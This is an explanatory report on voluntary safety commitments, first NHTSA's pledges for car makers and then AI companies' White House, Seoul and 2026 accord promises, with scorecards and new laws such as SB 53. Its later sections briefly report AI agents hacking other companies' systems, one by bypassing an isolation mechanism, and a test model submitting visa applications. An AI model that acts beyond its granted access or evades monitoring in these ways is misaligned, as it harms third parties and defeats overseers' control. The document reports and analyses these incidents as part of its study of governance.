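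The same companies had readily agreed to a test at 25 miles per hour, which fits the threat model's prediction that firms will accept the cheaper part of a demand first. The pledge gave drivers basic automatic braking sooner, but they may have waited longer for a better version. Whether drivers were better off overall depends on how soon NHTSA would have written a rule without the pledge, and a rule from 2018 might well have been weaker than the one from 2024.

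### Safety reports for automated vehicles

NHTSA made a very different request of companies developing automated vehicles. In September 2016, it asked them to send a safety assessment covering 15 subjects, such as cybersecurity and how the vehicle would respond to a fault. A year later, under a new administration, it reduced the list to 12 and encouraged companies to publish the result as a "voluntary safety self-assessment". NHTSA stated in the guidance that companies did not have to submit an assessment, that it could not compel them to, and that they need not delay testing while they prepared one.

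Waymo, Google's sister company, published the first voluntary safety self-assessment in October 2017. It was 43 pages long and explained in some detail how the company tested its vehicles. Other companies wrote much less. NHTSA had set no minimum, and it did not assess whether the descriptions were accurate or the safety measures good enough. A company could therefore publish mostly promotional material and still say that it had followed the guidance.

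On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the vehicle's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and had not been designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. The employee who was supposed to take over had been looking at a phone. The car was a Volvo with built-in automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system disabled whenever it was driving the car.

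Uber published its first self-assessment in November 2018, after the crash and shortly before it resumed testing. The investigators found that the company had lacked a proper safety plan and had supervised its test drivers poorly. A serious self-assessment might have revealed problems like these, but a company that wrote one carelessly could still have had the same crash.

In its November 2019 report, the board criticised NHTSA as well as Uber. Fewer than 20 companies had published a self-assessment, while more than 60 had permits to test in California alone. The board recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory for anyone testing on public roads and set up a process to evaluate them. Board member Jennifer Homendy said the agency had put technological progress ahead of saving lives.

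NHTSA kept the assessments voluntary, but in June 2021 it ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, or face fines. The reports gave the agency information about events on the road that self-assessments could not supply. In October 2023, a vehicle operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Cruise's first required reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

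### Case histories as evidence

A case history can disprove a sweeping claim. The braking pledge shows that companies sometimes keep voluntary promises, and the NAI's loss of members shows that an established code may not sustain itself. Dates can also rule out causes. Uber had not yet written its self-assessment on the night of the crash, so the document cannot have affected the company's conduct that night.

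The NAI's membership shrank when the FTC lost interest in behavioural advertising and grew when that interest returned, which is harder to dismiss as coincidence than a decline alone would be. But the FTC may have returned to the subject because the industry was booming, and a boom would also have increased the number of companies that could join.

Histories are much less useful for estimating how often codes succeed. Gellman and Dixon examined the leading privacy schemes of 1997 to 2007 and found that most had failed, but they count any scheme that disappeared as a failure, even if Parliament or Congress had replaced it with a good law. Historians are also more likely to write about a code that collapsed publicly than one that companies quietly followed.

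The two requests to the motor industry came from the same regulator in the same years, which removes some of the usual differences between cases. But the braking pledge involved a proven device, a fixed date, published counts and 20 established companies, while the self-assessments involved an unproven technology, no deadline and dozens of developers, some very new. Any of these differences could explain why the braking pledge worked so much better. If NHTSA had published an annual list of every company testing on public roads and marked those that had submitted nothing, the response would at least have shown how much publishing counts mattered.

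## How AI companies score on their promises to governments

An annual public count tracked the progress of car makers that had promised automatic brakes. The White House obtained safety promises from AI companies in 2023 but created no way to monitor compliance. Universities and campaign groups have since scored the companies, mostly using what the companies publish about themselves.

### The promises

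Seven companies made the first promises in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

- Testing: have staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous behaviour, which engineers call red-teaming.
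- Information sharing: work with other companies and governments to share what they learn about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
- Security: protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model.
- Outside reports: reward people who find flaws and report them.
- Labelling: mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them.
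- Public reporting: publish what models can do, where they fall short and how they performed in safety tests.
- Research: study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
- Public benefit: support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people learn about AI.

The promises applied only to models more powerful than those already in use. The companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force, but nobody defined how much testing or security would be enough.

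In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, which Britain and South Korea organised. Nine of them had also made the White House promises. The others were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China, and Elon Musk's xAI.

In the Seoul commitments, each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework had to state the thresholds at which risks would become intolerable and how the company would stay below them. Companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Because the commitments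 named a document and a date, outsiders could easily check at least whether each company had published its framework on time.

### Thirty questions for 16 companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had made the White House promises. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point on a question if its documents showed that it had done what the question asked, and zero if the researchers found no such document.

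The average score was 53%. (The abstracts of different versions give figures from 52% to 54%.) OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple came last with 13%. Companies did best on labelling, with an average of 92%, and averaged 64% on public reporting and 35% on testing. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

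Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% of them before the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time, so the researchers' agreement, corrected for chance, was only about 0.5. Marotta-Wurgler's coders of privacy policies eventually reached 0.88 on the same scale. The researchers disagreed partly because some promises were vague, and people can easily disagree about what it takes to "protect children". Meta got the point for that promise by working with child protection groups, even though Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

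The high average for labelling is also misleading. Half of the companies did not make models that produce sound or images, so they automatically earned all four points. Without the roughly 35 points that companies earned for promises that did not apply to them, the overall average would fall from 53% to about 50%.

### Counting silence as failure

Google's result for protecting model weights shows how the scoring works. Wang and colleagues asked three questions about this promise.

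| Does the company ... | Google's score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| keep model weights in a secure environment? | 0 | No information about weights in the training of Gemini, its main AI model |
| have a programme to detect threats from insiders? | 0 | No clear indication of one for Gemini |
| limit access to staff who need it? | 1 | Google stated that only necessary staff have access |

Google therefore scored 33%. Google got both zeros because information was missing, and it may have taken these precautions without describing them. If it did, a score based on its conduct would be 100%.

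Only the promise on public reporting committed companies to publish anything, so a company that said nothing about its security had not broken a promise. It may also have had a good reason for its silence, since a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but note that at least one company earned each of the three points, so others could probably disclose more without harm. That is a reasonable argument for more disclosure, but a score of zero is still not evidence of poor security.

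The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, deals with the same problem by not grading the security of model weights, because companies disclose too little about it for a fair comparison. The 17% is therefore best understood as the share of security measures that companies had publicly described. It also depends on the score given to Palantir, which does not develop frontier models. The 17% counts Palantir as zero, but the detailed tables in the same study give it full marks by default for protecting weights, which raises the average to 23%.

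Counting silence as failure is fairer when a company has promised to publish. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only five published safety test results that met the researchers' standard. Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia published some results, but none on whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Similarly, in the FTC's early surveys, more websites posted something about privacy than covered everything the agency wanted.

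The scoring could also be too generous. Cohere earned the point for outside testing by taking part in a single public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, although the White House text asked for a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" programme. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises and two with outsiders, but earned no points for testing because it had not described them in enough detail. A company that earned a point therefore did not necessarily do more testing than one that earned none.

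### The companies' own accounts

Eight of the companies have published accounts of what they did about the promises. Meta counted its public documents about its models as information sharing. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for this because they thought the promise required companies to share more with each other than with the public. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems.

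Meta's reading has some basis, since publishing information does share it with everyone. But if each company decides what its promise meant, nearly all of them can claim success. Wang and colleagues preferred a page on which Anthropic lists every commitment it has made and what it has done about each. The page does not prove that Anthropic kept its promises, but outsiders can use it to see where to look for evidence.

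Companies' own answers were broadly similar to the published record. A year after the first promises, *MIT Technology Review* questioned the seven original companies, and all except Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues' summary of the replies describes progress on testing, labelling and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, rewards for outsiders who report problems, or public reporting. This suggests that the published record roughly reflects where companies had put their effort, though the replies were also unverified.

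### Who met the Seoul deadline

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of published frameworks. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, had not been among the original 16 at Seoul. The 16 stood as follows:

| Position in March 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
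| Had since published a framework | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| Had published only a draft | xAI |
| Had published a similar document that METR did not list as a framework | IBM, Samsung |
| Had published nothing that METR listed | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Three quarters of the original companies had therefore published something. But when the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the companies against every part of the promise nine days after the deadline, it found that most had fallen short, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. The two findings are compatible because a draft that leaves out the thresholds still counts as a published document.

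xAI's finished framework is dated August 2025, six months late. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, nearly 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute. Neither faced a penalty for this under the Seoul commitments.

### What the frameworks contain

Most frameworks share the same basic plan. METR (2025) identified several common parts, including the abilities that would make a model too dangerous without new precautions, the security of its weights, restrictions on its use, and conditions for halting its release. For example, a company might commit not to release a model that could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon until its safeguards reliably blocked such requests.

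Such a rule works only if the company can tell when a model has crossed the threshold and someone has the power to stop the release. In July 2026, seven researchers and policy specialists reviewing companies for the Future of Life Institute found weaknesses on both points. Companies rarely expressed their thresholds as numbers, so it was hard for outsiders to know what test result would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leaders could overrule its safety advisory group. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, did not make clear who could halt a release without top executives' agreement. xAI had thresholds but no procedure linking them to release decisions.

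The reviewers thought Anthropic's framework was the most detailed, partly because it included outside checks on whether the company followed its own procedures. They gave it a B−, the highest grade for any framework. OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The institute wants much stricter control of AI, and its reviewers decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, so other experts might well have given higher grades. Specific findings, such as that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the safety group, are less open to that objection.

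A framework also has to affect what happens inside the company. Anthropic told the institute that it had put most of its framework into practice. The index records the same for Meta, but lists the work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Nobody outside the companies has checked most of these statements. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), which presents findings by international experts, describes companies' implementation of their frameworks as mixed.

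### Whether companies disclose more than before

Single scores cannot show whether companies are becoming more open. Two scorecards have appeared repeatedly, but both have changed what they measure.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a team led by Stanford researchers, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models, including training data, computing power and effects on society. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people used their models after release.

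Changes to the index account for some of that fall. The 2025 edition added questions about how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models, and it covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Meta appeared in both editions, so the new companies cannot explain its fall, but the new questions could explain part of it. A reliable comparison would score both years on the same questions.

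Cooperation with the index also varied. For 2025, seven of the 13 companies submitted reports on their models and the researchers wrote the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). When asked for the 2024 edition, companies revealed previously unpublished information on an average of about 17 of the 100 questions. Some of that year's openness may have been a response to the index, so it could fade if companies stopped taking part.

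Scores also varied widely between companies. The best scored around 75 in 2025, a middle group around 35 and the worst around 15, according to Stanford University (2025). IBM came first, although it had scored only 53% on the White House promises and zero on protecting model weights, so a company that is open about how it built a model may still say little about how it protects that model.

The AI Safety Index covers conduct and harm as well as disclosure. Its July 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 subjects. Five of them answered its survey, but xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition.

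| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D− |
| Mistral | – | F | D− |

Four of the eight companies in both editions received a lower grade, and only Meta received a higher one. The changes are smaller than they look. OpenAI scored 2.28 and needed 2.3 for a C+. The new edition also added two subjects, military work and serious safety incidents, which could lower a company's grade even if it kept every promise and disclosed as much as before. Some companies have improved since the first edition, in 2024. That year Anthropic got a C, Meta failed, and the other four companies got a D+ or lower, according to *"Future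 of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*.

Companies therefore publish more than they did in 2023 about how they plan to handle severe risks, but probably less than in 2024 about how they build their models and how people use them. They explicitly promised to publish their plans for severe risks, but not details of training data or computing power, which may also be useful to competitors.

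### What the companies would have done anyway

The Seoul promise almost certainly led some companies to publish frameworks. Of the 13 original signatories that had no framework when they signed, nine had published one, a draft or a similar document by March 2025. The promise did not prompt the earliest frameworks, because companies began publishing them in September 2023, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes. The British government acknowledged this in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, which asked developers to publish frameworks "unless they have already done so".

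The timing is the best evidence that the promise mattered. METR counted 12 companies with frameworks in March 2025, soon after the deadline, and the same 12 in December. If growing worry about AI had been the main cause, more companies would probably have published frameworks over those nine months. METR also describes the IBM and Samsung documents as responses to the Seoul promise.

Companies that never signed provide a weaker comparison. In the AI Safety Index, five of the seven Seoul signatories had frameworks by June 2026, while the two companies that had not signed, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had none. But both are Chinese, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that did sign, had none either. By 2026, laws on frontier AI in Europe and some American states had given other companies a separate reason to improve their frameworks.

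The effect of the White House promises is much harder to isolate. Wang and colleagues looked for what companies had done since the beginning of 2023, six months before anyone signed, and some of the evidence is even older. Meta earned two of its 20 points for a university partnership on climate change and a free course on AI, but the study's evidence for both is from 2022, so Meta clearly didn't start either because of a promise it made in July 2023.

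The companies that signed first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those that joined two months later. Two extra months can hardly explain so large a gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the promises better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and information sharing, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum's four founders set it up in the same month as the first promises, which asked companies to establish or join such a body. The promises may have encouraged them to create it, but these companies also had the most advanced models and probably the most safety staff.

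A better test would score what the companies had published by June 2023 on the same 30 questions, then compare the change in their scores with the change at companies that never signed. The 53% measures how much the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, including an unknown amount they disclosed before making the promises.

### Whether the promises spread testing

The best case for the promises is that they spread methods from a few leading laboratories to other companies. Before the Seoul summit, only a handful of companies had written down which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release. Within a year, an online shopping company, a South Korean search company and a technology group in Abu Dhabi had also done so, in frameworks with much the same structure. The Frontier Model Forum helped by publishing technical reports on how to test models and apply such frameworks. Its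 members later signed an agreement to share information about threats. In February 2026 the forum reported that they had shared such information, but it did not say which companies had shared what.

Meta's record is some evidence that practice changed as well as paperwork. Its grade rose from an F in the 2024 edition of the index to a D+ in the July 2026 edition, and the reviewers noted that it had run more tests, both on its own and with outsiders. Its rewards for reporting flaws also covered catastrophic risks. But Meta had been testing models before Seoul, and its competitors' example or upcoming laws could have led it to do more.

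Companies took longer to let governments test their models. At a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a *Politico* report from April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were giving new models to the US AI Safety Institute before release. They were the only two of the 16 companies to earn a point for sharing information with government.

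Even for these companies, outside testing may come too late to prevent some harms. OpenAI disclosed that many of its staff had started using its model before outsiders finished testing it. A dangerous model could already have done damage inside the company by then. The index's reviewers criticised OpenAI for this, but no other company had disclosed whether its outside tests took place before or after internal use began, so the others may have done no better.

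## What happened to AI commitments when they became costly and when laws arrived

An AI company can easily publish a safety framework, but following it is hard when that means delaying a product, losing a large customer or letting a competitor get ahead. Several companies have faced such choices since 2025.

### Late safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. In 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish such a report for every significant new model it released to the public. Google published a six-page card on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April.

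Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that a model card would follow once the model was generally available. But the public could already use the model, and Google had begun charging developers for it before the first card appeared. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. This looks more like avoiding the commitment than plainly breaching it, because nobody had defined "release" and Google could treat a widely used product as exempt by calling it an experiment.

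Other companies also released models without a report. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. This was a fair reading of the 2023 promises, which covered only models more powerful than those already in use. xAI could not make the same argument for Grok 4, which it presented in July 2025 as the most intelligent model in the world. It published the report about six weeks later.

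A model card is inexpensive to write, but delaying a finished model until the card is ready can cost a company weeks of sales when competitors release new models every few months.

### Promises to stop

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, went further in 2023 than any government had asked. The company committed to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular risk reports, some with outside review.

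Anthropic gave several reasons: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and a single company probably could not implement the strictest security measures by itself. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* magazine that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors carried on.

The last argument is a form of the free-rider problem. Suppose four companies are each six months from building a model with a dangerous ability. If one of them pauses, it loses customers and staff, and the other three still build their models in six months. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. By 2026 its models were much closer to the thresholds, so keeping the promise was far more likely to hurt its business. A promise that a company can withdraw at that point gives outsiders little protection.

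OpenAI had written a similar exception into its framework in April 2025, allowing it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the decision publicly and judge that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

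In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. The team responsible broke up in May 2024 after its leaders resigned. *Fortune* magazine reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received anything close to that share. OpenAI had not said how it would count the computing power or when it would report on it, so nobody outside the company could check.

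### Promises that companies kept

Anthropic did follow its policy in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, so it applied the stricter safeguards that the policy required. These included tighter security for the model's weights and filters that block dangerous requests. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, similar filters raised computing costs by about 24% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. About a week before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some employees with access to the systems that handle the weights.

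OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. It had no definite proof that its ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for that level of risk as a precaution. In both cases the company added safeguards and still released the product on time. Neither case shows what the company would have done if the framework had required it to withhold the model.

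Anthropic accepted a much larger cost in the same week that it dropped its commitment to pause. The US Defense Department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its contract of up to $200 million and its business with other defence contractors. Within hours, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department.

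Anthropic's refusal therefore did not stop the department from buying AI elsewhere, just as a pause would not have stopped other companies from training models. But a long pause might have left Anthropic unable to compete, while losing even a very important customer would not. The restrictions were also popular with many of Anthropic's staff and customers, who could easily see whether it had dropped them.

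A company may also restrict access to a model without promising to. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said its policy had not required the restriction. So when a company acts cautiously after making a promise, the promise may not be the reason.

### Frameworks that became legal duties

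California, New York and the European Union have now turned parts of the voluntary frameworks into law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Main duties for frontier developers | Publish a framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce severe risks; document models; protect them from theft |
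| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A company still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but the law requires it to follow what it has written and to publish any significant change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty. Anthropic supported the bill in 2025, partly because it thought competition would otherwise tempt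 companies to cut back on safety and disclosure.

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended version drops that ban, is much closer to California's law, and cuts the highest penalty from $30 million to $3 million.

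In Europe, a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI describes how companies can meet their mandatory duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that refuses must find another way to show that it complies with the Act, whereas companies that ignored an FTC staff report had no such obligation.

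The code also says that developers of the most powerful models must normally have independent outsiders evaluate them, which most earlier promises left out. A developer is exempt if it can show that its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer sends its framework and its report on each model to the EU's AI Office. It has to publish only a summary of these, and only where that helps to reduce the risk, so the public may learn less from the European reports than from the Californian ones.

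### What changed when the laws applied

Companies began publishing their reports sooner. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card and a separate report on severe risks, whereas the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had come three weeks after launch. xAI also published cards promptly for several models after Grok 4. These improvements came after the European duties began but before California's SB 53 took effect. It is hard to say which pressure mattered most, because the companies had also faced months of public criticism and may have been preparing for SB 53.

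A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less, just as the FTC's power to act against deception encouraged vague privacy policies. Anthropic dealt with this in December 2025 by publishing a compliance framework for California's SB 53 and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Two months later it dropped the voluntary policy's commitment to pause. SB 53 did not require companies to make that commitment.

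In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had checked the Seoul commitments, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developers' wishes, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI told *Fortune* that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. California's attorney general can take the matter to court under SB 53, an option that did not exist under the Seoul commitments.

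The law's penalty is small for the companies it covers. A company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for the law to apply, would pay at most $1 million for one violation, or 0.2% of its revenue. In Europe, a company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion. The European Commission could not impose such fines until August 2026, so there has been little time to see their effect.

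SB 53 also narrowly defines the incidents companies must report. Loss of control over a model counts if it kills or injures someone. If a model breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident may count only if the model deceived its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

This gap became important in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. OpenAI faces a class action over one of these breaches, at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The complaint relies mainly on California's computer fraud law. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it also cites SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the model acted autonomously. Damages could exceed the penalties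 in SB 53, which may give a company a reason to improve its controls whatever it has promised.

### The Joint Commitment

The hacking incidents also led to a new voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, after a lunch at the White House, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon sent representatives to the lunch but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

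Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the agreement and circulated a draft before the lunch. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. Like the data brokers of 1997, the companies largely wrote their own rules while politicians were considering stricter ones.

The text fits on one page. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* and the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* set out its four clauses:

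- Internal controls: each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- Internal team: a team inside the company ensures that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
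- External auditor: an outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses whether they do.
- Board committee: an independent committee of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditors.

The clause on hacking specifies an outcome, while the other three call only for people and procedures. A company could follow every procedure in the document and still break the hacking clause if its model attacked someone's computer.

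At first the agreement had no dates. The White House formed a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its charter took effect on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. The members asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks and planned a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents. They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

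The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that late notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated", but named no penalty. The government can hurt an AI company without passing a law, as the Defense Department had shown that February, so companies that sell to the government may have taken the warning seriously.

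On 3 December the companies accepted deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December they are to set up the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The government and the companies had not fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (IT之家, 2026).

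None of these deadlines had passed by early December, so it was too soon to judge whether the companies would meet them. The dates still improve on the September text, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor.

### Arguments for and against it

Supporters see the agreement as a first step that competitors could all accept. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg describing several layers of checks, from internal reviews to outside auditors and boards. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the moment "historic and consequential". Huang argued that safety and innovation do not conflict, because companies also develop technology to make AI safer. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's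 preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

This approach has some merit. The companies know more about their models than officials do, and they agreed on four measures in a single day after Congress had failed for months to agree on a bill. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, called the agreement "in many ways a positive step" but said it left other questions unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

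Critics think the companies have too little to lose if they break the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the dangers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as telling companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

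Outside auditors are the most promising part of the agreement, but they may not achieve much on their own. Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted common standards of measurement, a way to report failed tests to others and a duty to fix the problems testers find. Without these, she warned, testing could become "a checkbox exercise" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The Joint Commitment lets directors oversee fixes but doesn't require a company to delay a model until it has made them.

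TRUSTe's missed checks support Bogen's concern. Like TRUSTe, AI auditors will depend on fees from the companies they assess. They will also need access from those companies, and no regulator will check their work.

It is also unclear how much the agreement adds. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies already followed several of the practices. OpenAI, for instance, had a mechanism to isolate its models from the internet, but the model behind the Hugging Face breach bypassed it. Such a mechanism needs to work better, and a pledge to have "robust" controls will help only if the auditor tests them hard.

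### The Senate bill

Senators had been negotiating much stronger rules. A draft bill in September would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also have overridden state AI laws, making it more attractive to companies that dislike dealing with several sets of rules. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

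The effort soon faltered. By mid-September, Congress had almost no time left to pass a law before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). On the morning of the White House lunch, the same reporters wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations had stalled. Senator Mark Warner then tried to move an AI safety bill through the Senate, but a Republican objection blocked it. He promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

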